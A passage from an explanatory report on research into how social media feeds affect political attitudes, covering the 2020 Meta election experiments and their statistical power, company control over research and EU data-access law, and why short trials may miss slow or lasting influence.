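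The limits in the like-minded experiment are wider. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more on each of their eight measures. For affective polarisation, that would be nearly six years of growth. Seven of the eight estimates were 0.03 SD or smaller. The eighth measure, how closely people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology, rose by 0.056 SD, with a range from 0.001 to 0.111. If anything, seeing fewer like-minded sources was followed by slightly more partisan voting, but this result was not significant after correction.

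Those limits apply to Facebook users in general. For the participants themselves, the experiment was much more sensitive, as its minimum detectable effect shows. This is the smallest true effect that a study would usually find, meaning with 80% probability at the 5% significance level:

minimum detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. With 23,377 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison of averages has a standard error of 0.013 SD and a minimum detectable effect of 0.037 SD. The researchers report a smaller minimum detectable effect for affective polarisation, 0.019 SD, because they adjusted for people's answers before the experiment. This adjustment improved precision because someone who disliked the other party in August usually still disliked it in November. A minimum detectable effect of 0.019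 SD implies a 95% confidence interval that extends about 0.013 SD either side of the estimate.

The result is less certain when extended to all Facebook users, because the volunteers were more educated than most users and saw more like-minded content. To correct for this, the researchers gave some people's answers more weight than others', which made the estimate depend heavily on a smaller number of people.

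Tom Cunningham, a former economist at Facebook and Twitter, complains that discussion of the experiments has been almost entirely about whether there was "an effect" and has rarely covered its size. His *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* estimates that the three experiments on the order and sources of posts changed affective polarisation by less than 0.03 SD, compared with a national rise of 1.1 SD over 40 years. Cunningham roughly guesses that social media's total contribution is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure, because they briefly change one person's feed and leave everyone else's alone. Twenty times 0.03 SD is 0.6 SD, just over half the national rise.

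That calculation gives only an upper bound, and the multiplier is a guess. Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise, partly because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed and because other countries haven't seen a similar increase.

### What 208 million users saw

Another study in the project, led by Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, used combined data on 208 million American adults whose politics Facebook could estimate, so it did not need volunteers. The researchers followed 640,000 links to political news, each of which users had shared more than 100 times between September 2020 and February 2021.

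As Iyer explains, they compared three audiences for each link. The potential audience consists of everyone who could have seen it, for example because a friend posted it. The exposed audience actually saw it in their feeds, and the engaged audience clicked on it, liked it, commented or passed it on. For each audience, the researchers calculated how far liberals and conservatives were separated:

segregation = conservative share of the audience around a typical conservative − conservative share of the audience around a typical liberal

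Segregation would be zero if conservatives and liberals saw the same links. It would be 0.35 if the links a typical conservative sees had audiences that were 70% conservative, and the links a typical liberal sees had audiences that were 35% conservative. The study found about that level among people who saw news from the same websites.

Audiences for political news were more ideologically segregated among people who saw it than among those who could have seen it, and more segregated still among those who engaged with it. This suggests that both the feed's selection and people's own choices separate liberals and conservatives. Links posted by Pages and groups had more segregated audiences than links posted by friends. Of the links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers, though the Center for Social Media and Politics notes that such links were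 a very small proportion of political news.

The study therefore covers almost the whole population that the experiments sampled, and it suggests where in the system liberal and conservative audiences separate. But it did not measure users' attitudes or randomly assign the links they saw, so a website's audience may be mostly conservative because the site made its readers conservative or because conservatives sought it out. Earlier algorithmic recommendations may also have shaped the potential audience by leading people to the Pages and groups they follow. Posts with links to political news made up only 3.9% of what users saw, so their feeds could still be fairly mixed overall even though this material was strongly segregated.

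### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

The chronological-feed experiment needed its comparison group's feed to stay the same, but Facebook kept changing it. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, report that Meta made 63 temporary changes to its algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper on the experiment did not mention these changes. Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and early March 2021. The experiment ran until 23 December, so it overlapped with the first seven weeks of this period.

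This affects the finding that the chronological feed contained 69% more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic one. Suppose the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment. Without them, the share would have been about 3.4% instead of 2.6%:

2.6% ÷ (1 − 0.24) = 3.4%

The chronological feed's 4.4% would then have been only 28% higher. The true correction must be smaller, because the fall began nearly six weeks into the experiment. The two papers also define untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of most of the changes is not public.

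Bagchi and colleagues argue that the changes affect the experiment's validity as well as its conclusion. Guess and colleagues assigned people at random, so the difference between the groups is still an effect of having the chronological feed instead of the one Facebook was running at the time. But many readers wanted to know about Facebook's ordinary algorithm, and the experiment is weaker evidence about that than its first reports suggested. A reader who concluded that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from unreliable news would be relying partly on measures that Meta later withdrew.

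The criticism applies less strongly to the finding on polarisation. The first post-election survey began on 4 November, so people who answered it immediately had spent nearly six weeks with a feed that was probably close to normal. But a calmer feed in the following weeks could still have hidden a difference that the ordinary algorithm would have produced by December.

The chronological feed is also a poor stand-in for a better algorithm. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that it was never a reasonable alternative, because users liked its content less and saw more untrustworthy posts. A ranking designed to reduce polarisation might still do so, even though the chronological feed did not.

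### Why didn't attitudes change?

Meta interpreted the results as showing that its feeds have little influence. Clegg (2023), then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. This view has some support, since political posts made up 6.9% of what the median US user saw on Facebook. Neil Malhotra, a lead researcher on the chronological-feed and reshare experiments, told Savchuk that political attitudes are "very sticky", and that people who find a feed less engaging may turn to cable TV or other websites that are just as polarising.

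A later trial suggests that the Facebook experiments may have changed the wrong posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a language model to find hostile political posts on X as they appeared in people's feeds, and moved them up or down. It detected a change in feelings towards the other party with 1,256 people in only ten days. The like-minded experiment had removed only about one uncivil post a day from the average participant's feed. Feeds may therefore affect these feelings through a small number of hostile posts, which mostly remain when the sources or order of posts change.

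Another explanation is that people's political attitudes were hard to change so close to the election. By the autumn of 2020, Americans had heard about the candidates for months from many sources, and Allcott and colleagues cite evidence that political adverts work better earlier in a campaign and in elections that get less coverage. The deactivation experiments fit this explanation, because leaving Facebook reduced issue polarisation before the 2018 midterms but not before the 2020 presidential election. However, Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X in the summer of 2023, more than a year before the next presidential election, and switching the algorithm off also had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

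The choice of outcomes may matter more. Feelings about the two parties are among the most stable political attitudes people have, whereas opinions on a recent event are still forming. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, people gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime (0.11 SD) and became more favourable to Russia's position on the war in Ukraine (0.12 SD). Their affective polarisation and party allegiance did not change significantly. If the researchers had measured only those last two outcomes, they would have reported no political effect. But the choice of outcomes cannot be the whole explanation, because switching the algorithm off did not change the less stable attitudes either.

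This asymmetry is the main evidence that earlier exposure may already have had its effect. On X, the accounts that people had followed because of the algorithm stayed in their feeds after it was turned off. Facebook users in 2020 had often spent years joining groups and following Pages, and a chronological feed still shows posts from them. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture the effects of previous use. They found no sign that cutting like-minded content affected newer and longer-standing members differently. That counts against a slow build-up over many years, but if most of the influence comes in the first few months on a platform, nearly everyone in the sample would have been influenced before the experiment began.

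The direction of the change could also matter. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources, and Nyhan and colleagues note that increasing it might polarise people more than reducing it depolarises them. They recommend experiments on new users, which would help show whether feeds have little influence or have an early influence that lasts. The 2020 results are evidence against preference drift if feeds have little influence, but if the influence comes early and lasts, the experiments would have produced the same results with people whose preferences had already drifted.

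## Can research that needs a company's permission be relied on?

Meta paid for the 2020 experiments, altered the feeds and kept the data on its own systems. It also had a stake in the results, since evidence of harm could lead to regulation. The outside academics accepted this arrangement because only Meta could change the feeds of tens of thousands of people. How much the findings can be trusted depends on what the agreement let Meta influence.

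### The terms of the 2020 partnership

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. According to Facebook's 2020 announcement of the project, they chose the other 15 outside researchers. Meta paid for the research but not for the academics' time, because the academics wanted no financial tie to the company.

They also declined to become temporary Meta employees, a common arrangement that gives researchers direct access to company data. They therefore never held the raw data on individual users, but they could check the code and watch on a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran analyses. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, arranged the matching with voting records, and Meta never had those records.

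Meta and the academics registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before the studies began, so that readers could check whether any results were missing. Meta could review a paper before publication and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not reject the paper. The academics had the final say over the interpretation and the text.

Meta had more power over the designs. Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, interviews Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project from its first months. Wagner says Meta could refuse a design that endangered users' privacy or broke a law or contract. Meta also refused to build anything new, so academics who wanted to invent features that might reduce polarisation could test only changes such as a chronological feed or deactivation. This helps explain why none of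 the 2020 experiments tested a feed designed to reduce political hostility.

### The model behind it

The partnership grew out of Social Science One, an organisation that Gary King and Nathaniel Persily founded after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook data. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (2019), they write that a company's employees and consultants can see its data but need its approval to publish, while outside academics can publish freely but lack the data.

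Their solution was to divide the work between two groups. A few senior academics sign confidentiality agreements, see everything they need inside the company, and give up the right to publish research based on what they see. They choose questions that the data could answer. Other academics then compete for access to the data and can publish without needing the company's approval. If the company withholds something, the senior group must say so publicly. Eight charitable foundations provided the initial funding so that the researchers would not depend on Facebook's money.

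*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers waited almost two years for the data. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that the dataset left out a large share of the users it should have covered. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate.

The 2020 partnership kept the freedom to publish but dropped other parts of the model. Meta provided the money, and Stroud and Tucker picked people already connected with Social Science One instead of holding an open competition. Under the model, only people who give up the right to publish get a full view of the company. The academics who designed the 2020 studies also published them, so they never got that view.

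Wagner reports that one team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the company could have provided such data, since another team on the project was using a form of it. Wagner can't tell whether Meta's staff had withheld this information or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees said that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. The missing data matters for preference drift because the later experiment on X suggests that an algorithm's influence can persist through the accounts it leads people to follow.

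### "Independence by permission"

Wagner spent more than 500 hours observing the Facebook election project and conducted 41 interviews. Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project was not a model for future collaborations. Wagner's commentary in *Science* included the line "independence by permission is not independent at all", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*

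One of Wagner's concerns was the order of publication. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. The first headlines reported that Facebook had little effect. However, these experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to publish in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order.

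Clegg defended the arrangement by saying that Meta had no authority to restrict the findings, whether or not they suited the company. The lead academics had argued that it overcame two obstacles: privacy concerns had led companies to withdraw data that researchers once used, and elections are hard to study rigorously after they are over. Wagner agrees that the experiments probably could not have happened any other way. Some members of the team were long-standing critics of Facebook, and the academics stopped Meta from releasing Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

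These safeguards limit a company's influence over findings more than its influence over which questions researchers can study. Suppose the council in the breakfast reader's town lets an outside auditor publish whatever she finds, but lets her examine only the spending on roads and libraries. Her report could be accurate and still omit the failed building project.

The results of the 2020 Meta experiments are credible for the feed changes that Meta allowed, and similar findings from X and WhatsApp support them. But none of the Meta experiments switched an algorithm on for people used to a chronological feed, which is the change that shifted attitudes in the later experiment on X.

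### Results that nobody can repeat

Even a trustworthy result may stop applying once the platform changes. *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* (Munger, 2024) describes a tension between precise estimates and knowledge that applies more broadly. The usual remedy is to repeat the study, but Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* explains that Meta is unlikely to agree to this and that the platforms of 2020 no longer exist. For example, the test of a chronological feed on Instagram took place before the app moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021.

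A more recent study had the same problem by the time it appeared. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that the researchers admit the intervention they tested is no longer possible in the US, where Meta ended third-party fact-checking in April 2025.

Munger concludes that governments should regulate social media without waiting for firm knowledge of its effects, since even the platforms lack that knowledge. This is a judgement about how to act under uncertainty, so someone could accept the argument about replication and still prefer to wait.

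*Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues, 2024) replies to an earlier, more general version of Munger's argument. It argues that researchers can use what they know about how the world works to apply findings to new settings. For instance, if an algorithm influences people through the accounts they follow, the finding from X should apply to other sites where follow lists remain in place after the algorithm is switched off, but less to TikTok, where the algorithm chooses nearly everything. This reasoning is only as reliable as the explanation it depends on, and nobody yet knows why the 2020 experiments found so little.

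### Research that companies keep to themselves

Bak-Coleman and colleagues are more concerned about studies that are never published. Technology companies constantly measure their users, so they are likely to discover harms during ordinary business, but their researchers usually need approval to publish.

Selective publication can mislead even if every published study is honest. Suppose a feed reduces people's interest in local politics, and a company runs ten studies, each with an 80% chance of detecting the effect. On average, two will miss it. If the company publishes only those two, readers will see two sound studies and conclude that the feed has no such effect.

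The standard of proof can also vary between studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers accepted a significance level of 10% in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. The 2020 project's researchers required 5% after correcting for multiple tests, so they did not count the apparent effect of leaving Facebook on votes for Trump as statistically significant. The stricter rule is defensible for a study with many outcomes, and the researchers had set it in advance. The inconsistency is a better reason to doubt the reported benefits than to accept the effect on votes.

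Preregistration also gives less protection than it seems. One of the 2020 papers disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan but didn't mention the temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm. A company could also test designs privately before registering the one it likes best. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't accuse the academics of misconduct, but they want journals to require independent ethical approval and registration for company research, partly because a register would show how many studies go unpublished.

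Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports on a case that US school districts brought against Meta and other companies. According to court filings, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study in 2020, called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta then stopped the research and dismissed the result as a product of the "existing media narrative", although one of its researchers insisted that the effect was causal.

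Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. Fast Company reports Meta's fuller explanation, that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". People who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and report that they do.

Participants in deactivation experiments always know whether they have left the platform, which is a real weakness. But it is a better reason to run a stronger study than to stay silent about the results. Meta took part in a stronger study the same year, the election experiment, which also found a small emotional benefit from leaving Facebook. That result was unfavorable to Meta, so its publication suggests that the partnership's rules had some effect. Outsiders can't judge Project Mercury, because the underlying documents were not public when the filings appeared. The project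 measured mood rather than preferences, so it does not show that Meta has hidden evidence of preference drift.

### Working without the company

Researchers have several ways to avoid asking for permission, but none of them gives the control that Meta's engineers had in 2020.

| Method | What researchers can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Record or reorder posts on a volunteer's computer | Does not work inside phone apps |
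| Data donation | Study records that users download and share | Few people volunteer, and the records may omit what users saw |
| Experiment using existing options | Pay people to leave or to change a setting | Cannot test a feed the platform does not offer |
| Legal right to data | Obtain internal records | Does not make a platform run an experiment |

A browser extension can test the kind of new feed that Meta would not build, as one did in the trial that moved hostile posts on X up or down. Data donation can give researchers a record of what people watched before a study began, which no new experiment can supply. TikTok users provided such a record when they shared their viewing histories with NYU.

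Companies can still make it risky to collect data directly from users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report legal threats against researchers who did so. X told some academics to delete data they already held or pay $42,000 a month. Meta offers some data for approved projects, but on restrictive terms. In a collaboration with the Center for Open Science, it is giving four laboratories data on teenagers' use of its platforms, but the laboratories may not ask which posts the teenagers saw. A researcher with such data could link heavy use to a change in attitudes but could not tell whether political posts were responsible.

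### A legal right to data

The EU's Digital Services Act takes the decision about data access away from the company. Article 40(4) lets researchers ask for internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks", which include harm to civic discourse and elections. A study of whether feeds weaken the demand for political correction could plausibly qualify.

The researchers apply to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, usually Ireland, decides whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes and seek mediation. It can also suggest how researchers should gain access, but under the rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, its suggestions do not bind the regulator.

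Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator turned them down in February 2026 on five of seven grounds (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*). They had not justified the data they wanted in enough detail or shown that they could keep it secure. They had also not proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, and advise others to treat an application as a legal case that needs a university's lawyers and security staff. Small research groups may find that hard to arrange.

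Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Irish regulator had not yet made its first formal request to a platform when the law firm Matheson wrote its guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, around mid-2026. However, AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, applied in the first week for data on whether people still visit websites after reading Google's AI summaries, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe it as already using its access in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

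Public data is easier to get. Article 40(12) gives researchers a right to data that anyone can see on a platform, and Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* reports a Berlin ruling that they can enforce this right in the courts of the country where they work. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* (2026) reports that the Commission's first fine was €120 million against X, partly for restricting researchers' access to public data and partly for misleading account badges and poor transparency about advertising.

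### Access to chatbot users

AI developers often let outsiders test how their models behave, but these tests don't show how users change. To study that, researchers need to follow real people over time and examine their conversations with the models, which are often more private than social media posts.

OpenAI's collaboration with the MIT Media Lab, published in 2025, shows one way to arrange such research. MIT led a four-week randomised trial of about 1,000 people, with OpenAI staff as co-authors. OpenAI separately used automated tools to analyse ordinary users' conversations. This protected users' privacy but left the company in sole control of the data, much as Meta was in 2020. The project studied emotional well-being, and OpenAI's agreement was with one laboratory rather than open to any qualified researcher.

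Outsiders can do more with chatbots than with feeds, because many developers sell access to their models. A researcher could build two versions of a chatbot, one that volunteers political views and one that doesn't, and randomly assign people to use one or the other for months. But the developer's own consumer product may have different instructions and store more information about its users, so the results might not apply to it.

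Researchers are about to gain a legal route to ChatGPT data. Schumacher (2026) reports in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that on 31 August ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot covered by the Digital Services Act's rules for the largest services. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that ChatGPT's obligations, including data access for researchers, start in January 2027. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine based on its 159.1 million search users in the EU. It is not yet clear how much data researchers will be able to get on conversations without a web search, where much of a chatbot's influence on its users might occur.

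## Why might experiments lasting weeks miss slow change?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted between a week and three months, but many people use feeds for years. Experiments this short could miss slow change even if researchers had full access to a platform's data. How much this matters depends on how quickly a feed's influence wears off.

### A push that fades

Suppose a feed lowers the average interest in council news by 0.002 SD each week. On the town's scale from 0 to 10, where the SD is 2 points, that is 0.004 points. Meanwhile some of the earlier influence wears off, as people forget what they saw or hear something different from a neighbour. If e is the size of the weekly push and d is the share of past influence that fades each week, then

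effect this week = (1 − d) × effect last week + e

Starting from zero and repeating this step for T weeks gives

effect after T weeks = e × (1 − (1 − d)^T) ÷ d

Over time the effect approaches e ÷ d, the level at which each week's push just offsets the amount that fades. The table shows the size of the effect when 1% or 20% of past influence fades each week.

| Time with the feed | 1% fades each week | 20% fades each week |
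|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 0.012 SD | 0.007 SD |
| 6 months | 0.046 SD | 0.010 SD |
| 1 year | 0.081 SD | 0.010 SD |
| 5 years | 0.185 SD | 0.010 SD |
| Long-run limit | 0.200 SD | 0.010 SD |

After six weeks the two cases look similar, but one long-run effect is 20 times as large as the other. A shift of 0.2 SD against a measure that 52% of voters favour would cut its support to 44%, while a shift of 0.01 SD would leave it with a majority.

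### What a six-week trial can detect

The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors, as in the 2020 trials. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for 80% of estimates to be significant.

The standard error depends on the number of people in each group (n) and on the correlation between their answers before and after the trial (r):

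standard error in SD = √(2 × (1 − r²) ÷ n)

If the correlation (r) between people's earlier and later answers is 0.8, the earlier answers account for 64% of the variation in the later ones, leaving 36% unexplained. With 20,000 people in two equal groups, the standard error is √(2 × 0.36 ÷ 10,000) = 0.0085 SD, and the minimum detectable effect is 0.024 SD. A six-week trial of this size would probably miss both the slow-fading and the fast-fading effect, detecting the first about 28% of the time and the second about 14% of the time.

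Detecting the slow-fading effect of 0.012 SD with 80% probability would take about 82,500 people, and distinguishing it from the fast-fading effect would take roughly 600,000. A longer experiment would need fewer people. In the slow-fading case, the effect reaches 0.024 SD after 13 weeks, and 20,000 people are then enough to detect it. This assumes that few participants drop out and that their earlier answers predict their later ones just as well over the longer period.

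The 2020 Facebook trial on like-minded sources lasted about that long, and its estimates were precise enough for its own participants. But it reduced the share of the feed that came from like-minded sources by only a third. If that also reduced the weekly push by a third, the expected effect would be 0.008 SD, which the trial would probably have missed.

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform have the same limit. Suppose the breakfast reader's neighbours have used the feed long enough for its effect to reach 0.2 SD. After six weeks away, 0.2 × 0.99⁶ = 0.188 SD remains, so their interest in the council has recovered by only 0.012 SD. If a deactivation experiment finds no change, the platform may therefore never have influenced anyone, or it may have a large influence that fades slowly.

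In this model, starting to use the feed and stopping have equal and opposite effects, no matter how long people used it beforehand. The experiment on X tested both starting and stopping.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues recruited X users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for seven weeks. About 85% said they did so always or most of the time. When the experiment began, 76% of participants were on the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and the other 24% were on the chronological feed. The table shows the answers of all four groups, divided by initial and assigned feed.

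| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

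Switching the algorithm on produced the 0.12 SD conservative shift described earlier. Switching it off moved the same index of attitudes by a statistically insignificant 0.017 SD, also in a conservative direction. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation changed by less than 0.005 SD either way. The shift in attitudes seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

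The researchers had some participants install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, to see what the algorithm changed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common. The accounts that people followed after switching to the algorithmic feed also changed their chronological feeds, which contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

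This could explain why the model's symmetry failed. In the model, the weekly push stops when the algorithm does, but follow lists can keep much of it going.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Only 556 people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, so the gap between 8.0% and 11.7% amounts to about ten people. No one in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The researchers inferred that its influence lasts by looking at people who had used it before the experiment, who followed much the same kinds of accounts whether or not they kept it.

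### Is the asymmetry real?

One significant result and one non-significant result do not prove that two effects differ. If switching on and switching off had equal and opposite effects, the two estimates would sum to roughly zero. They sum to 0.141 SD (0.124 + 0.017). The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.049 for this sum, and so a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry.

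Differences between the users are harder to rule out. Only 1,206 participants began on the chronological feed, and they had actively chosen it. They were more likely than the others to have a college education (63% against 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, the results held. But the researchers acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

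People who had opted out of the default algorithmic feed had probably seen it before, since Twitter introduced it in 2016. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect of returning to an algorithm rather than the effect of first exposure.

The size of the shift is also uncertain. For users who began on the chronological feed, the standard error was about 0.043 SD, so the minimum detectable effect was 0.12 SD, about the same as the estimate. Any estimate below 0.084 SD would not have been statistically significant, so an experiment of this size could have detected a true effect of 0.05 SD only by overestimating it.

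Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the team had not expected such a one-directional result (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026), so repeating the experiment with more users of the chronological feed would be valuable. The result has some support from several studies of places with slanted media, which found larger political effects when people start using social media than when they stop.

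### Four and a half months with new creators

For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged most of them to follow five new accounts on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. One group received recommendations for progressive political commentators, another for progressive creators who usually covered subjects such as food or fashion but sometimes discussed policy, and a placebo group for creators who avoided politics.

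A third of the people in each group could also earn $20 every two weeks by answering questions about the videos. Those people watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator, and the main results are about them.

Participants' policy views ended up about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal with either kind of progressive creator than with the non-political creators. Part of this gap arose because the non-political (placebo) group became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think the quizzes led this group to spend more time on social media while right-leaning content was prominent. They detected no effect on voting, protest or other political participation. Managers of the programme that supported many of the creators helped design the study, but only the academics had access to the data.

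The researchers surveyed participants in late October, after about ten weeks, and again in January. If only 1% of past influence faded each week, the effect after 19 weeks of exposure should have been about 1.8 times the effect after ten. But differences in policy views were clearest in October. By January, the most lasting difference was in donations, where people who had followed progressive creators still favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by about ten percentage points more.

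This doesn't fit steady accumulation, but the election took place between the two surveys, and the creators changed subjects after it. Each group that took quizzes also started with only about 360 people, too few to tell with any confidence whether a 0.1 SD effect grew or shrank.

Influence could still grow slowly through trust. Creators who rarely discussed politics (20% of their videos) influenced policy views about as much as the commentators did (77%), and participants rated these creators as more trustworthy. Chmel and colleagues argue that four months may be too short to form the attachment that long-term followers feel, so their experiment probably underestimates creators' influence on those followers.

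### Eighteen months of uncensored internet

A longer experiment in China changed something closer to the demand for political correction. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside those who already used software to get around censorship and offered a random two-thirds of the rest free access to such software for 18 months.

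Access alone had almost no effect on what students read. Nearly half never activated the software, and even those who used it regularly spent almost no time on blocked news sites. An experiment can therefore give people access to content for a long time without exposing them to much of it.

Some of the students with access also received encouragement for four months. Newsletters about foreign news sites had little effect during the first two months. Four quizzes followed, which paid $2.50 each and required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The students began to read it and continued after the payments stopped. The amount they were willing to pay for uncensored access rose by 34%, and about 23% of them bought a subscription when the free one ended.

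The final survey took place 13 months after the last quiz. On an overall measure of knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and plans, the median student with both access and encouragement had moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th, a shift of about 0.2 SD if scores follow a bell curve. These students were more likely to want changes in China's institutions, but no more likely to protest. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* adds that they reported 21% less trust in the government and were 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad.

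If 20% of past influence had faded each week, almost none of the quiz period's influence would have remained after 13 months. But the students kept reading, so the result may reflect continued exposure more than slow fading. As with the follow lists on X, a temporary change seems to have altered what people chose to see afterwards, and those choices could then sustain the effect.

Chen and Yang think the students underestimated the value of uncensored news until they tried it. If so, their increased demand for it was a derived change of preference, like that of a breakfast reader who discovers that the council reports are more useful than she thought. The experiment involved no recommender, and elite students in Beijing are an unusual population. But it shows that a researcher who measured political attitudes after giving students access and nothing more could wrongly conclude that uncensored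 news has no effect.

### Two decades of Fox News

No experiment has controlled what people watch for 20 years, but cable television provides a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside researchers' control expose some people to a channel more than others. Fox News, a conservative channel, has different channel numbers in different parts of the US, which affects how much people watch it. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used this variation to estimate that an extra 2.5 minutes of viewing a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched more because of the channel number.

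This method fails if cable companies gave Fox better positions in places that already leaned Republican. The researchers therefore checked whether Fox's cable position predicted how much local satellite subscribers watched it, since those subscribers share their neighbours' politics but do not use the cable line-up. Cable position did not predict their viewing, which makes local taste a less likely explanation.

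Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024) found in *From viewers to voters* that Fox News moved both Americans' ideology and their party identity to the right between 2000 and 2020. Party identity was among the outcomes that did not change in the seven-week experiment on X. These results fit the idea that the most stable political preferences respond only to years of exposure.

The evidence from Fox is suggestive at best, because Fox and X differ in much more than the length of exposure. Editors at Fox choose a consistent political line, while X's algorithm gives each user a different mixture of posts. The studies of Fox also measure different effects, so we cannot read the difference between their estimates as growth over time. The Dominion Post describes an early study that compared places with and without the channel and estimated that Fox's arrival in a market produced a Republican gain of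 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. Martin and Yurukoglu instead measured the effect of extra minutes of viewing.

### When short trials overstate

A short trial can also make an effect look more important than it is. If the attitudes of X users kept moving by 0.12 SD every seven weeks, they would shift by 0.9 SD in a year. Even if 1% of the accumulated shift faded each week, the long-run effect would be about 1.8 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the population past 96% of people. If 20% faded each week, the long-run effect would be only 0.15 SD. The seven-week result fits both fading rates equally well, but a 1.8 SD shift is hard to believe.

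In the table of X users, the influence also seems to level off quickly. After seven weeks with the algorithm, 40.9% of people who had switched to it held no positive view of Ukraine's president, compared with 41.0% of people who had used it all along. The shares for policy priorities were also nearly equal. If this comparison is fair, most of the algorithm's effect on these opinions arrived within weeks, and further years added little. But the two groups had initially chosen different feeds, so their opinions might have differed without any algorithm.

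People may also come to resist influence over time. Chmel and colleagues describe a study by Kim and York (2025) of Instagram influencers who suddenly began posting about politics after the outbreak of the Israel–Hamas conflict. Their loyal followers became less engaged. A trial that ended before engagement fell would overstate the influencers' long-term effect.

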